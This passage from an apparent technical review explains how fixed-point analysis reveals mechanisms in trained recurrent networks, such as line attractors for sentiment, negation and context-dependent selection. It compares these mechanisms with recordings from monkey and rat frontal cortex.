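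The test replaced the network with the chain of linear systems mentioned earlier. After a new pulse, the previous value must replace the older one, and the new value must replace the previous one. The chain's mean squared error was 0.074 for the first replacement and 0.0067 for the second, or typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.08. It therefore stored the new value well but shifted the previous one only roughly. The full network processed the pulse itself, and the linear systems took over only when the pulse ended, which made the chain's task easier.

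Sussillo and Barak also added random noise to the recurrent weights. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place, but the network's state changed faster on it and the output drifted. At the noise level they examined most closely, the average squared error was still below 0.01, so the mechanism does not require finely tuned weights.

### Keeping score along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied fixed-point analysis to networks trained on real text. The networks read a review one word at a time and then classified it as positive or negative. The team trained a plain RNN and three gated designs, the LSTM, the GRU and the UGRNN, in which learned gates control how much of the state each new word overwrites. The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

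Two or three principal components captured most of the variance in a network trained to classify sentiment. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a search with the input set to zero found about 500 approximate fixed points. They lay along a curve aligned with the output weights, so the position of the network's state along the curve determined its prediction of the review's sentiment. The slowest mode at these points had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. After about 175 words, the length of an average review, the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's initial effect on it, compared with 17% for a mode with a time constant of 100 words.

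The linearization also explains how words move the state along this line attractor. The slowest mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line, and its left eigenvector picked out the lasting part of each word's effect. That part had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones, so the network in effect keeps a running score of positive and negative words.

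The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, so the linearized network classified much worse than the original. This reflects a weakness in the approximation more than in the proposed mechanism, because a linear network trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, also did well, scoring 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1 to 95.8% for the gated networks, and beating all four RNNs on IMDB.

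Nearly every combination of network and data set had the same kind of line attractor. One exception was the plain RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation and scored slightly below the bag-of-words classifier.

### How "not" changes the next word

The gated networks used word order, unlike a running score, which gives "not bad" and "bad not" the same value. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review. Their best network, a GRU, then lost about 4% of its accuracy, which brought it close to the level of a bag-of-words classifier.

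They first studied the problem in an invented language where every word has a value from -2 to 2. In this language, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. A network trained on it again had a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along the line. "Extremely" and "not" pushed the state off the line, to places where the same words have different effects. The state returned after one step for "extremely" and four for "not", the same as the number of words each one modifies.

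The GRU trained on real reviews worked in much the same way. Its input Jacobian, which determines the effect of the next word, depends on the state h roughly as

J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [m_p · (h - h*)] A_p

where h* is a point on the line. Each vector m_p is a direction away from the line, and the matrix A_p describes how a displacement in that direction changes the effect of every word. Three such terms captured 98% of the variation in the Jacobian after modifying words.

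To see how this produces negation, suppose there is only one direction and the change rescales a word's value. The word's usual value is then multiplied by 1 + s, where s is the displacement. "Not" sets s to -2, so the next word's value is multiplied by -1. If s decays with a time constant of 4.3 words, the factor is about -0.26 after two intervening words and +0.21 after four. "Not" therefore reverses the values of words that follow closely and weakens those of words a little later. In the real network, the size of the change also differs from word to word.

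Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for words with this kind of effect by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. Words that changed it substantially included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two dimensions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the displacements, with negating words on one side and intensifying words on the other. Displacements decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one dimension and 4.3 in the other.

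Two further tests make this one of the best-supported mechanisms in the field. When the researchers removed the state's component in the modifier directions at every step, the network still added up ordinary words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". Its accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words, whereas removing randomly chosen directions made almost no difference. They also added the mechanism to the bag-of-words classifier, along with the extra weight that the GRU gives to words near the start and end of a review. This raised the classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, about 90% of the way to the GRU's 95.84%.

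The displacements move the state away from the fixed points and do not appear in the first two principal components. An analyst who examined only the line attractor would have missed them.

### Shared parts in a network with many tasks

The networks described so far each perform a single task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. Typically, a stimulus indicates a direction on a circle, and the network has to respond in that direction or the opposite one, either immediately or after a delay. Other tasks require it to compare or categorize two stimuli. A separate rule input identifies the task. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, which is why, according to *Computation-through-Dynamics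 Benchmark*, fixed points can explain such networks.

The simplest case is a network trained on only one of the tasks, remembering a direction and later responding in it. Before the stimulus, the state rests at a central fixed point surrounded by a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus pushes the state outwards, and when the stimulus ends, the state settles at the point on the ring that corresponds to the remembered direction. During the delay, the ring lies in dimensions that do not affect the network's output. The cue to respond tilts the ring into dimensions that do, and the response begins. *JEDI* reports a similar arrangement, a central point and an approximate ring, in a model fitted to the simulated activity of a multitask network.

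Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks use the same ring by changing the input from one task's value to the other's in steps of 5% and searching for fixed points at every step. If the points move smoothly and keep their stability, the two tasks share what the researchers call a dynamical motif. By this test, tasks that require memory of a direction shared one ring attractor, and two categorization tasks shared a pair of attractors, one for each category. The categorization tasks also shared an unstable fixed point that pushes the state away from the category boundary.

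A task with an immediate response and one with a delayed response in the opposite direction failed the test, because the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the interpolation. The two tasks could still share a motif, since a different path between their inputs might have connected them smoothly. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and these still reused motifs, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the sharing.

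They then clustered the units by the periods in which each unit's activity varied most, and silenced clusters in six experiments. Silencing a cluster that was active during delayed responses impaired only tasks with such a response. In the two memory tasks they examined closely, the ring no longer tilted towards the output, while the fixed points for the stimulus period barely moved. Silencing a cluster involved in responding in the opposite direction had little effect on tasks that required responding in the same direction. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that such lesions impair related tasks together, and the changed fixed points explain why.

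Motifs don't always match groups of units, though. The cutoff between clusters is arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions the researchers combined neighboring clusters. The match also depended on using units whose activity can't be negative. Networks with tanh units, whose activity can take either sign, had similar motifs, but these were spread across units so that silencing individual clusters could not isolate them.

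A learning experiment provides stronger evidence that motifs are reusable parts. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on 14 tasks, leaving out another that requires remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one. They froze all the network's existing weights and trained only the weights from a new rule input, one number per unit. The network learned the missing task quickly. A network first trained on just two tasks did about as well, if one task contained the reversal and the other the memory. Networks that had never learned the reversal were slow and unreliable, and those with no earlier training did badly. Since the recurrent weights could not change, the successful networks must have solved the task by moving their state into dynamics that already existed.

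### When the expected attractors are missing

In all these cases, the fixed points looked roughly as one would expect from the task. Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model were an exception. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) gave plain RNNs only random noise as input and trained them to produce outputs with the same statistics as such a model. The networks' fixed points did not match the obvious guess, which is that there is one attractor for each hidden state and noise occasionally knocks the network from one to another.

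Each trained network settled at a single fixed point without input. With noise, its state moved around a closed loop, slowing in regions that corresponded to different outputs and crossing quickly between them. For more complex processes, such as three hidden states with jumps between any two, the network had several such loops.

Setting the input to zero is misleading here because noise with an average of zero can still change the average dynamics. The units output max(z, 0), so a unit with z = 0 outputs 0 without noise but about 0.4 on average with noise of standard deviation 1. A fixed-point search with zero input therefore analyzes a different system from the one that performs the task. Torre and colleagues concluded that standard linearization around fixed points offers "limited insight" into these networks.

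In a network of 150 units that imitates a process with two hidden states, examining short runs from many starting states, and then the connections, revealed what triggers switching. Two larger groups of units accumulate noise, and each group excites its own set of three "kick neurons", which are silent while the network's state lingers and become active as it starts to switch. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state where it was, as did cutting off the noise to the group that drives them. Doubling their activity made the state overshoot, while the same changes to other units did not disrupt the switching. The dynamics explain what the network does over time, but explaining what triggers a jump depends on these six units.

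Intent detection, in which a network has to work out what a user wants from a short request, produced a milder surprise. According to *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), the attractors of a network that sorts text into N classes generally form a shape with N - 1 dimensions, such as a line for two classes or a triangle for three. The same team followed this up in a longer study. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to recognize seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but in the examples they present first, four or five were enough to capture 95% of the variance. Starting from more than 25,000 states, they found these fixed points:

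| Network | Units | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has an attractor for every intent, but the states at the ends of sentences formed seven compact clusters, each aligned with the output weights for one intent. One possible explanation is that requests are short, so the state only has to be in the right region when the last word arrives and may never need to settle at an attractor. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues located and classified the fixed points without perturbing the networks or testing how words move the state between the points, so it remains unclear what the fixed points do.

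The clusters were more informative than the fixed points on a second data set, which consisted of airline queries, nearly three quarters of them with the same intent. Queries about meals, with only six training examples, did not form a cluster, and the network never recognized them. Queries about flight numbers formed a cluster, but the output weights were poorly aligned with it, so the network missed most of these queries. The two failures would probably need different remedies.

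An attractor may also have little to do with training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state over a series of steps. A fixed-point search found a single attracting fixed point at every step. This point moves as processing continues, and the state follows it one step behind. An untrained version also had attracting fixed points, so the attraction comes from the design. The learned part must therefore be the path the fixed point takes.

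### What the researchers knew beforehand

Most of these networks are small, with between 10 and 1,000 units, and the researchers chose tasks that require little memory. They knew before the search what the network had to store for the flip-flop, the moving average and the remembered direction, so they could easily recognize eight attractors, a sheet and a ring, respectively, as the solutions. If nobody could describe a network's task, researchers could infer from a line of slow points that it stores one continuous quantity, but not which one. Sussillo and Barak cautioned that the method might not work on higher-dimensional problems.

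The inputs also suited fixed-point analysis, because most were brief pulses or constant values, and each word the sentiment networks read changed the state only slightly. Driscoll and colleagues note that none of their 15 tasks produced limit cycles, and that fixed points may not capture tasks with complex output patterns or continuously changing inputs.

Knowing the task also helped researchers notice what an explanation left out. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that a running score kept along a line attractor was not the whole mechanism, because the gated networks beat the bag-of-words classifier on Yelp and because English has phrases like "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another.

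## How can a network ignore an input that it still receives?

Some tasks go further than negation and require a network to use an input in one context and ignore it in another. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) found that irrelevant evidence still reached the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to flexible behavior, even though the obvious solution would be to block it before it reached the circuit that makes the decision. They then trained an RNN on a similar task and used its fixed points to explain how a network can discard an input after receiving it.

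### Two questions about the same dots

Mante and colleagues showed two macaques, A and F, a cloud of moving colored dots for 750 milliseconds. Some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and either red or green was more common. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the motion or the color, and after a delay the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Motion and color varied independently in strength, so they often favored different targets. Both monkeys learned to base their choices mainly on the relevant evidence.

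The team recorded in and around the frontal eye field, an area that helps select and trigger eye movements. They collected 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which combine the spikes of several neurons. They recorded most of these units in separate sessions and pooled them into one population. Single neurons had mixed selectivity, so the researchers looked for choice, context, motion evidence and color evidence in the activity of the whole population. They reduced the average responses to 12 principal components and used regression to estimate how strongly each unit's firing rate depended on each variable. Across all units, the estimates for one variable form a direction in state space. For motion, this is roughly the direction in which motion evidence moves the population's activity. The researchers then made the four directions orthogonal to get a separate axis for each variable.

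While the dots were visible, the state moved gradually along the choice axis, towards opposite ends for the two targets. The evidence also pushed the state sideways along the motion and color axes, and stronger evidence pushed it farther. In monkey A, irrelevant and relevant evidence caused deflections of comparable size. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the state farther along the motion axis than relevant motion of intermediate strength did, although the irrelevant motion barely affected the monkey's choices and the relevant motion affected them strongly.

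Mante and colleagues compared these trajectories with three possible mechanisms. In the first, early selection, the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex, and relevant evidence pushes the state straight along the choice axis. In the second, context changes the direction of the inputs, so that motion evidence pushes along the choice axis only when motion is relevant. In the third, context turns the choice axis itself towards the relevant input. Irrelevant evidence deflected the trajectories, and the trajectories curved, which is evidence against early selection. The other two mechanisms predict that some axes turn between contexts, but the axes that the researchers estimated separately for each context pointed in much the same directions. The team rejected the assumption shared by all three mechanisms, that an input affects the choice to the extent that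 it overlaps with the choice axis.

Color in monkey F was the only one of the four cases that didn't fit. Color evidence produced nearly the same pattern of activity as the choice, with a correlation of 0.85 across units, as early selection predicts. But color also left a weak trace along its own axis in both contexts, so Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early selection in this case. Their argument therefore rests on motion in both monkeys and color in monkey A.

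### A selection vector that turns with context

The trained network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy color signal and a constant input that indicated the context. It had to output +1 or -1 at the end of the trial, depending on the relevant signal. The motion and color signals had the same strength in both contexts, so the network could not solve the task by receiving less of the irrelevant signal.

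Mante and colleagues found many approximate fixed points along a line in each context when the sensory inputs were off. The two lines never exist together, because each context input defines its own dynamical system. At every point one eigenvalue was close to zero and the others had strongly negative real parts, so each line approximates a line attractor. Each line stores the evidence accumulated so far and has an ordinary attractor at each end, one for each choice.

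To see how the network selects an input, the researchers started it at a fixed point and gave it a brief pulse of motion or color. A motion pulse moved the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. As the state then relaxed back to the line, it traveled farther in the same direction if the pulse was relevant, but moved back to roughly where it had started if the pulse was irrelevant.

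A system of two variables is enough to reproduce this behavior. Let the line attractor lie along (1, 0), so that x₁ is the stored evidence. A motion pulse moves the state from the origin to (1, 1), and a color pulse moves it to (1, -1). In the motion context, the dynamics are

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = -x₂

After a motion pulse, x₂ adds to x₁ while decaying as e^(-t), so x₁ = 2 - e^(-t) rises from 1 to 2. After a color pulse, x₂ starts at -1 and subtracts from x₁ as it decays to 0, so x₁ = e^(-t) falls from 1 to 0. The network therefore retains only the motion pulse.

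In the color context, only one sign changes:

dx₁/dt = -x₂

dx₂/dt = -x₂

Now the motion pulse ends at 0 and the color pulse ends at 2. In all four cases the pulse first moves the state by 1 along the line, so the initial projection onto the line does not determine what the network stores.

The selection vector determines how far each pulse ultimately moves the state along the line. It is the left eigenvector s for the zero eigenvalue, scaled here so that its dot product with (1, 0) is 1. In the motion context, s = (1, 1), and its dot product is 2 with the motion pulse and 0 with the color pulse. In the color context, s = (1, -1), and these values swap. The state always relaxes at right angles to the selection vector. In the motion context, for example, its velocity is (x₂, -x₂), perpendicular to (1, 1), so s · x stays constant until the state reaches the line.

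This requires non-normal dynamics, in which the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. In the motion context, the decaying mode lies along (1, -1), at 45 degrees to the line attractor. The color pulse lies entirely in that mode, so it decays completely. If the eigenvectors were orthogonal, the selection vector would point along the line attractor, and both pulses would leave the same lasting trace of 1.

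The context input can change the sign in the first equation even though the recurrent weights are the same in both contexts. It does this by moving the fixed points to a different part of state space, where the units have different gains (the slopes of their tanh curves). Suppose x₂ affects x₁ through two intermediate units, one that excites x₁ and one that inhibits it. If one context input raises the inhibiting unit's net input to 3, that unit's gain falls to about 0.01, so small changes in x₂ affect x₁ almost entirely through the exciting unit. The other context input can saturate the exciting unit instead. A constant input to x₁ can cancel the saturated unit's steady output.

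In the trained network, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one everywhere along both lines. The linearized equations also reproduced the full network's response to pulses well. These results are strong evidence about how the network works. The evidence that prefrontal cortex works the same way is less direct because it rests on a qualitative resemblance between the network's trajectories and those of the cortex.

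### Evidence that persists and rotates

In the network, the deflections along the motion and color axes lasted as long as the inputs did, but in the cortex they faded before the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues suggested that the inputs to prefrontal cortex weaken once the monkey has decided.

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalyzed the recordings and found that information about motion and color persisted for as long as the dots were visible. The original regression had given each variable a single axis. Aoi and colleagues gave each variable as many axes as a statistical criterion justified, which was at least three in monkey A and at least two in monkey F. The information had seemed to fade in the original analysis because the activity turned away from the one direction it measured.

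For nearly all variables, the state moved outwards along a straight line and then rotated, with rotation dominating from about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Aoi and colleagues checked the rotations with the same kind of surrogate test used earlier on motor cortex. The rotations for motion, color, choice and context passed, although those for color were less consistent in monkey F.

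As the trajectories changed from straight to rotating, the monkey's choice became easier to decode. By 300 to 350 milliseconds, Aoi and colleagues could decode it with better than 95% accuracy from artificial trials that combined separately recorded neurons. They suggest that the rotation begins when the monkey commits to a decision. This is plausible but hard to confirm with these data, because the monkey did not move its eyes until at least 300 milliseconds after the dots had disappeared.

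When monkey A made errors on trials with weak evidence, the evidence decoded from its neural activity tended to point towards the wrong target. Both monkeys' activity still indicated the correct context on the vast majority of error trials. The monkeys therefore seem to have erred mostly by misjudging the evidence, and only rarely by mistaking the context.

Aoi and colleagues conclude that the selection-vector mechanism is consistent with the early, straight phase but cannot readily explain the rotation by itself. The network could still use this mechanism to select the relevant evidence early, and some other process could transform that evidence later. But the rotation means that a line attractor and a selection vector describe only part of what prefrontal cortex does during this task.

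### Two mechanisms that fit equally well

Aoi and colleagues also found that the decoded evidence was slightly closer to zero when it was irrelevant, which hints at some weakening of the input. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, tested whether such changes in the input could account for the whole effect. Instead of training a network on the task and comparing it with the recordings, they fitted linear dynamical systems directly to the recorded activity:

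x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x is a low-dimensional state from which the model reconstructs the firing rates, A describes the recurrent dynamics, and B gives the directions in which the inputs push the state. The researchers inferred the time course u of the inputs from the data and penalized large inputs to prevent the model from attributing the whole response to them.

Like the trained network, one class of models could change the dynamics (A) between contexts but not the input (B), while the other class could change B but not A. For monkey A, the two classes were equally good at predicting conditions left out of the fit. A model that could change both did no better, and one that could change only the starting state did much worse. So explaining the recordings requires context to change the dynamics or the input, but the recordings don't determine which.

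The best fits captured only 27% of the variance, partly because Soldado-Magraner and colleagues had not smoothed the data and had included neurons that rarely fired. A more flexible model that can represent nonlinear dynamics did hardly any better. This suggests that linear dynamics describe the activity within each context well, and that a generally poor fit doesn't explain the tie between the two mechanisms.

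The model needs only small changes in the input. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues estimated that irrelevant motion was on average 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant color 22% weaker than relevant color. The input directions for signed motion and color evidence turned by about 33 and 25 degrees between contexts. Turns of this size can have a large effect if they move the input away from the selection vector. For example, if relevant motion lies at 57 degrees to the selection vector, a 33-degree turn in the right direction makes it orthogonal and removes its entire lasting effect. Yet the trajectories look much the same on the original axes, and both models reproduced them. The team's original argument against a changing input direction therefore rules out only changes large enough to see in those plots.

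The researchers then repeated the analysis on a trained RNN whose inputs they knew to be the same in both contexts. Both classes of models again fitted equally well, so a good fit alone can't identify the mechanism. The one clue was that the models with changing inputs needed very many dimensions and extreme amplification to fit the RNN. In the fits to prefrontal cortex, neither class showed such signs of fine-tuning.

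The fits also revealed features of the cortex that the trained network lacked. A simple line attractor has one slow mode, but in monkey A, 35 to 55% of the fitted modes were slow (time constants above 224 milliseconds), compared with 20 to 22% in fits to the trained network. The best models also needed 13 to 18 dimensions, although the task has only four variables.

In both classes of models, the relevant evidence first entered modes that rotated at more than one cycle per second and decayed over 140 to 224 milliseconds, then moved to much slower modes with little or no rotation. Aoi and colleagues also found that the activity changes character during the trial, but they saw trajectories rotate late, whereas in the linear models rotational dynamics mostly shape the early response. Both analyses used the same recordings, so the disagreement comes from how they separate the inputs from the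 recurrent dynamics.

### Splitting the effect of context

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed how the two mechanisms relate mathematically. Let i be the displacement that a pulse of evidence causes and s the selection vector, so that the pulse's lasting effect along the line attractor is s · i. Both vectors may depend on context. If the subscript R marks the context in which the evidence is relevant and I the one in which it is irrelevant, solving the task requires

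s_R · i_R - s_I · i_I > 0

Write s̄ and ī for the averages over the two contexts, and Δs and Δi for the differences between them, relevant minus irrelevant. Then s_R = s̄ + ½Δs and s_I = s̄ - ½Δs, and the same holds for i. Multiplying out gives

s_R · i_R = s̄ · ī + ½ s̄ · Δi + ½ Δs · ī + ¼ Δs · Δi

s_I · i_I = s̄ · ī - ½ s̄ · Δi - ½ Δs · ī + ¼ Δs · Δi

When we subtract the second equation from the first, the terms s̄ · ī and ¼ Δs · Δi cancel, which leaves

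s_R · i_R - s_I · i_I = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The term s̄ · Δi is the part of the effect due to a change in the input, and Δs · ī is the part due to a change in the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues divide the change in the input into a direct part, parallel to the line attractor, and an indirect part, at right angles to it. Any network that solves the task with a line attractor in the same direction in both contexts must use some mixture of these three components.

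The earlier two-variable example can illustrate each component in pure form. The table shows a motion pulse, with the line attractor along (1, 0) throughout:

| What changes with context | Input when relevant | Input when irrelevant | Selection vector when relevant | Selection vector when irrelevant | Difference along the line at first | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | 0 | 2 |
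| Input, indirectly | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, directly | (1, 1) | (-1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The irrelevant input is as strong as the relevant one in every row, so a network can change its input without blocking it. Strength alone is a poor guide to what the network will store. For example, when the selection vector is (1, 1), the network does not store an input of (2, -2), even though it is twice as strong as an input of (1, 1). Pagan and colleagues make the same point against studies that infer early selection from a weaker representation of irrelevant evidence.

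The table also shows that measuring the state along the choice axis can reveal how much of the effect comes from a direct change in the input, but can't separate a changed selection vector from an indirect change in the input. A direct change makes the two contexts differ immediately, while the other two both make the difference grow gradually along the same curve, 2(1 - e^(-t)).

### Where the original analysis could not look

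Mante and colleagues had found that their network used only changes in the selection vector, but their method could not have found anything else. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after*, traced the problem to the choice of variables. One can describe a unit by its net input x, before the tanh function, or by its firing rate r, after it. Near a fixed point, with each symbol now standing for a displacement from that point, a discrete-time network obeys

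x(t+1) = W D x(t) + u(t)

r(t+1) = D W r(t) + D u(t)

where W holds the weights, u is the sensory input and D is a diagonal matrix of the units' gains. Context changes D. In the equation for x, which Mante and colleagues used, the sensory input is always u, so every effect of context appears in the dynamics. In the equation for r, the input is D u and can change with context too.

Both equations predict the same lasting effect, because the selection vectors satisfy s_xᵀ = s_rᵀ D, and therefore s_x · u = s_r · (D u). Suppose an input reaches a single unit and context lowers that unit's gain from 1 to 0.1. The unit's entry in the selection vector shrinks if we describe the network by its net inputs, but the input shrinks if we describe it by its firing rates. Whether context changes the input or the selection vector therefore depends partly on the description we use. A comparison between a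 network and recorded spikes should use firing rates, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had analyzed when they studied how "not" changes the effect of later words.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on their version of the task and analyzed them in terms of firing rates. Most still relied mainly on a change in the selection vector, so the original conclusion about trained networks still largely held. But they could also engineer networks with any mixture of components by choosing new input weights for trained ones. These networks, including those that relied entirely on a direct change in the input, performed the task and produced trajectories that qualitatively resembled the recordings. Training evidently finds only some of the solutions compatible with the data.

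In Langdon and Engel's rival account, context suppresses units that carry irrelevant evidence. Pagan and colleagues place an idealized version of this account at the extreme of the range where only the input changes, and only indirectly.

### Rats that solve the task differently

To find out which components animals use, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the task. Each trial contained 1.3 seconds of brief tones at random times, 40 per second on average. Each tone was low or high and came from the left or right speaker. In one context the rat had to turn to the side that had played more tones, and in the other it had to choose a side based on whether high or low tones were more common. Because the researchers knew when each tone occurred, they could estimate how the neural population responded to a single pulse of evidence, which the continuous dots had not allowed.

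Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats, mostly from the frontal orienting fields, which may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye field. As in monkey A, irrelevant evidence still deflected the population state. The choice axes for the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average, which supports the assumption that the line attractor points in the same direction in both. They note that this assumption may not hold everywhere, because another team found choice axes that rotated between tasks in monkey parietal cortex. In that case, Pagan and colleagues' equation needs a fourth component.

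For each rat and each kind of evidence, the team measured how the difference between contexts developed along the choice axis after a pulse. In some cases the difference appeared almost at once, as expected if context changes the input directly. In others it grew gradually. The same rat could show different patterns for location and pitch, and one pattern did not predict the other.

The theory links these neural differences to behavior. If the effect of context develops gradually, there is little time for context to change the effect of a tone heard just before the decision. In the two-variable example, the effect of a pulse differs between contexts by 1.9 if the pulse arrives 3 time units before the decision, but by only 0.19 if it arrives 0.1 time units before. If context changes the input directly, the difference is 2 in both cases. Rats with a more gradual neural response should therefore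 show a steeper drop in the effect of context on their choices towards the end of the stimulus.

The data supported this prediction. Across the seven rats and two kinds of evidence, the neural and behavioral slopes had a correlation of -0.73 (P < 0.01). The team used pulses from the first half of the stimulus for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioral one, so the correlation can't come from analyzing the same pulses twice. But the sample is small, and for location or pitch alone, the correlation was -0.71 but reached only P < 0.1. The recordings were also uneven, with 2,047 neurons from one rat and 54 from another.

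This is good evidence that position along the choice axis influences the rats' decisions and that they differ in how quickly context takes effect. It doesn't show how much the selection vector turned in any rat. Pagan and colleagues could not measure the selection vector in the brain, and they acknowledge that recurrent dynamics faster than their time resolution could look like a direct change in the input.

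### What a perturbation could settle

Studies of the frontal areas recorded in these tasks support three conclusions: irrelevant evidence can reach these areas, choice-related activity builds up in a similar direction in both contexts, and context changes how the evidence affects that activity. These conclusions hold for most of the cases studied, but color in monkey F remains uncertain. Pagan and colleagues list other studies that favor early selection, so the brain may use early selection in some tasks or individuals. Researchers have directly observed a selection vector turning towards the relevant input only in trained networks. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) likewise assumes that existing recordings can't distinguish a changed selection vector from a changed input.

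Soldado-Magraner and colleagues propose an experiment that might distinguish networks whose dynamics change with context from networks whose inputs change. In simulations, they pushed the state of their fitted models along each of the 20 largest principal components of the recorded activity at the start of the analyzed period. Pushes along several of these directions grew strongly before fading in models whose dynamics change, but simply decayed in models whose inputs change. Models in which both change fell in between. The contrast was much clearer in the whole population than along the choice axis, so an experimenter would have to push the population in several chosen directions and record enough neurons to see whether the disturbance grows.

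## Does a trained network show how the brain does the same task?

Mante and colleagues proposed a selection vector for prefrontal cortex because they had found one in a trained network whose activity resembled the activity recorded from monkeys. Many studies of trained RNNs use this reasoning, and it can fail in three ways. Another network trained on the same task might use a different mechanism. Several mechanisms might fit the recordings equally well. The brain might not respond to a disturbance as the proposed mechanism predicts.

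### Thousands of networks on the same tasks

If a mechanism depends on arbitrary choices, such as the type of unit, there is little reason to expect it in a brain. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues therefore trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, producing sine waves at a frequency set by the input, and integrating whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal indicated. The networks covered four designs (the plain RNN, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two nonlinearities (tanh and ReLU), three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of regularization. The researchers trained each of the 96 combinations 30 times from different random starts.

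They first compared the shape of the activity. Their main measure, SVCCA, reduces each network's activity to the principal components that hold about 95% of the variance, then applies canonical correlation analysis. Sussillo and colleagues had used canonical correlation analysis to compare networks with motor cortex. Under SVCCA, networks clustered by architecture and nonlinearity. In the integration task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. Unless untrained networks score clearly lower, a high correlation between a network and a brain area may therefore reflect the choice of units more than how either one solves the task.

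The researchers then compared the networks' fixed points. For the flip-flop, they started each network 100 times close to each of its fixed points, recorded where the state ended up, and made a graph of which fixed points led to which. The one-bit memory described earlier would give a graph with three nodes. Its two attractors lead only to themselves, and the unstable point between them leads to each about half the time. The graph would be the same whether the network had two units or two hundred, and however its activity curved through state space. The graphs for the trained flip-flop networks were very similar across all the designs and both nonlinearities.

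The other tasks gave similar results, with more exceptions. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each input, with a slowly growing oscillation near the target frequency. In the integration task, every design approximated a line attractor, but the plain RNN stored the total in a single slow mode, while the gated networks spread it over many. The points along the line were also arranged differently in tanh and ReLU networks.

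The graph comparison works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the flip-flop networks with an unusual number, which were less than 10% of the total. The agreement among the rest is still impressive, but the task probably explains part of it, since a network that must hold any of eight memories for an unpredictable time would clearly benefit from eight attractors.

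### Comparing flows instead of shapes

Searching for fixed points requires the network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the flows of two systems from their activity alone. DSA first extends each state with a series of earlier states. In this larger space, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics over the whole range of activity and not only near a fixed point. The analyst fits a matrix to each system that predicts the next extended state from the present one. The distance between systems with matrices A and B is then

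d(A, B) = min over C of ‖A - C B C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The minimum removes differences that come only from the choice of axes.

For example, suppose one system makes a quarter turn at every step and visits (1, 0), (0, 1), (-1, 0) and (0, -1), while a second visits (3, 0), (0, 1), (-3, 0) and (0, -1). The second path is stretched, but DSA rescales every axis to the same variance before fitting, so both systems get the same matrix and their distance is 0. A third system follows the same circle as the first but makes an eighth of a turn per step. No rotation or reflection can make its matrix match the first system's, and the distance between them is about 1.08.

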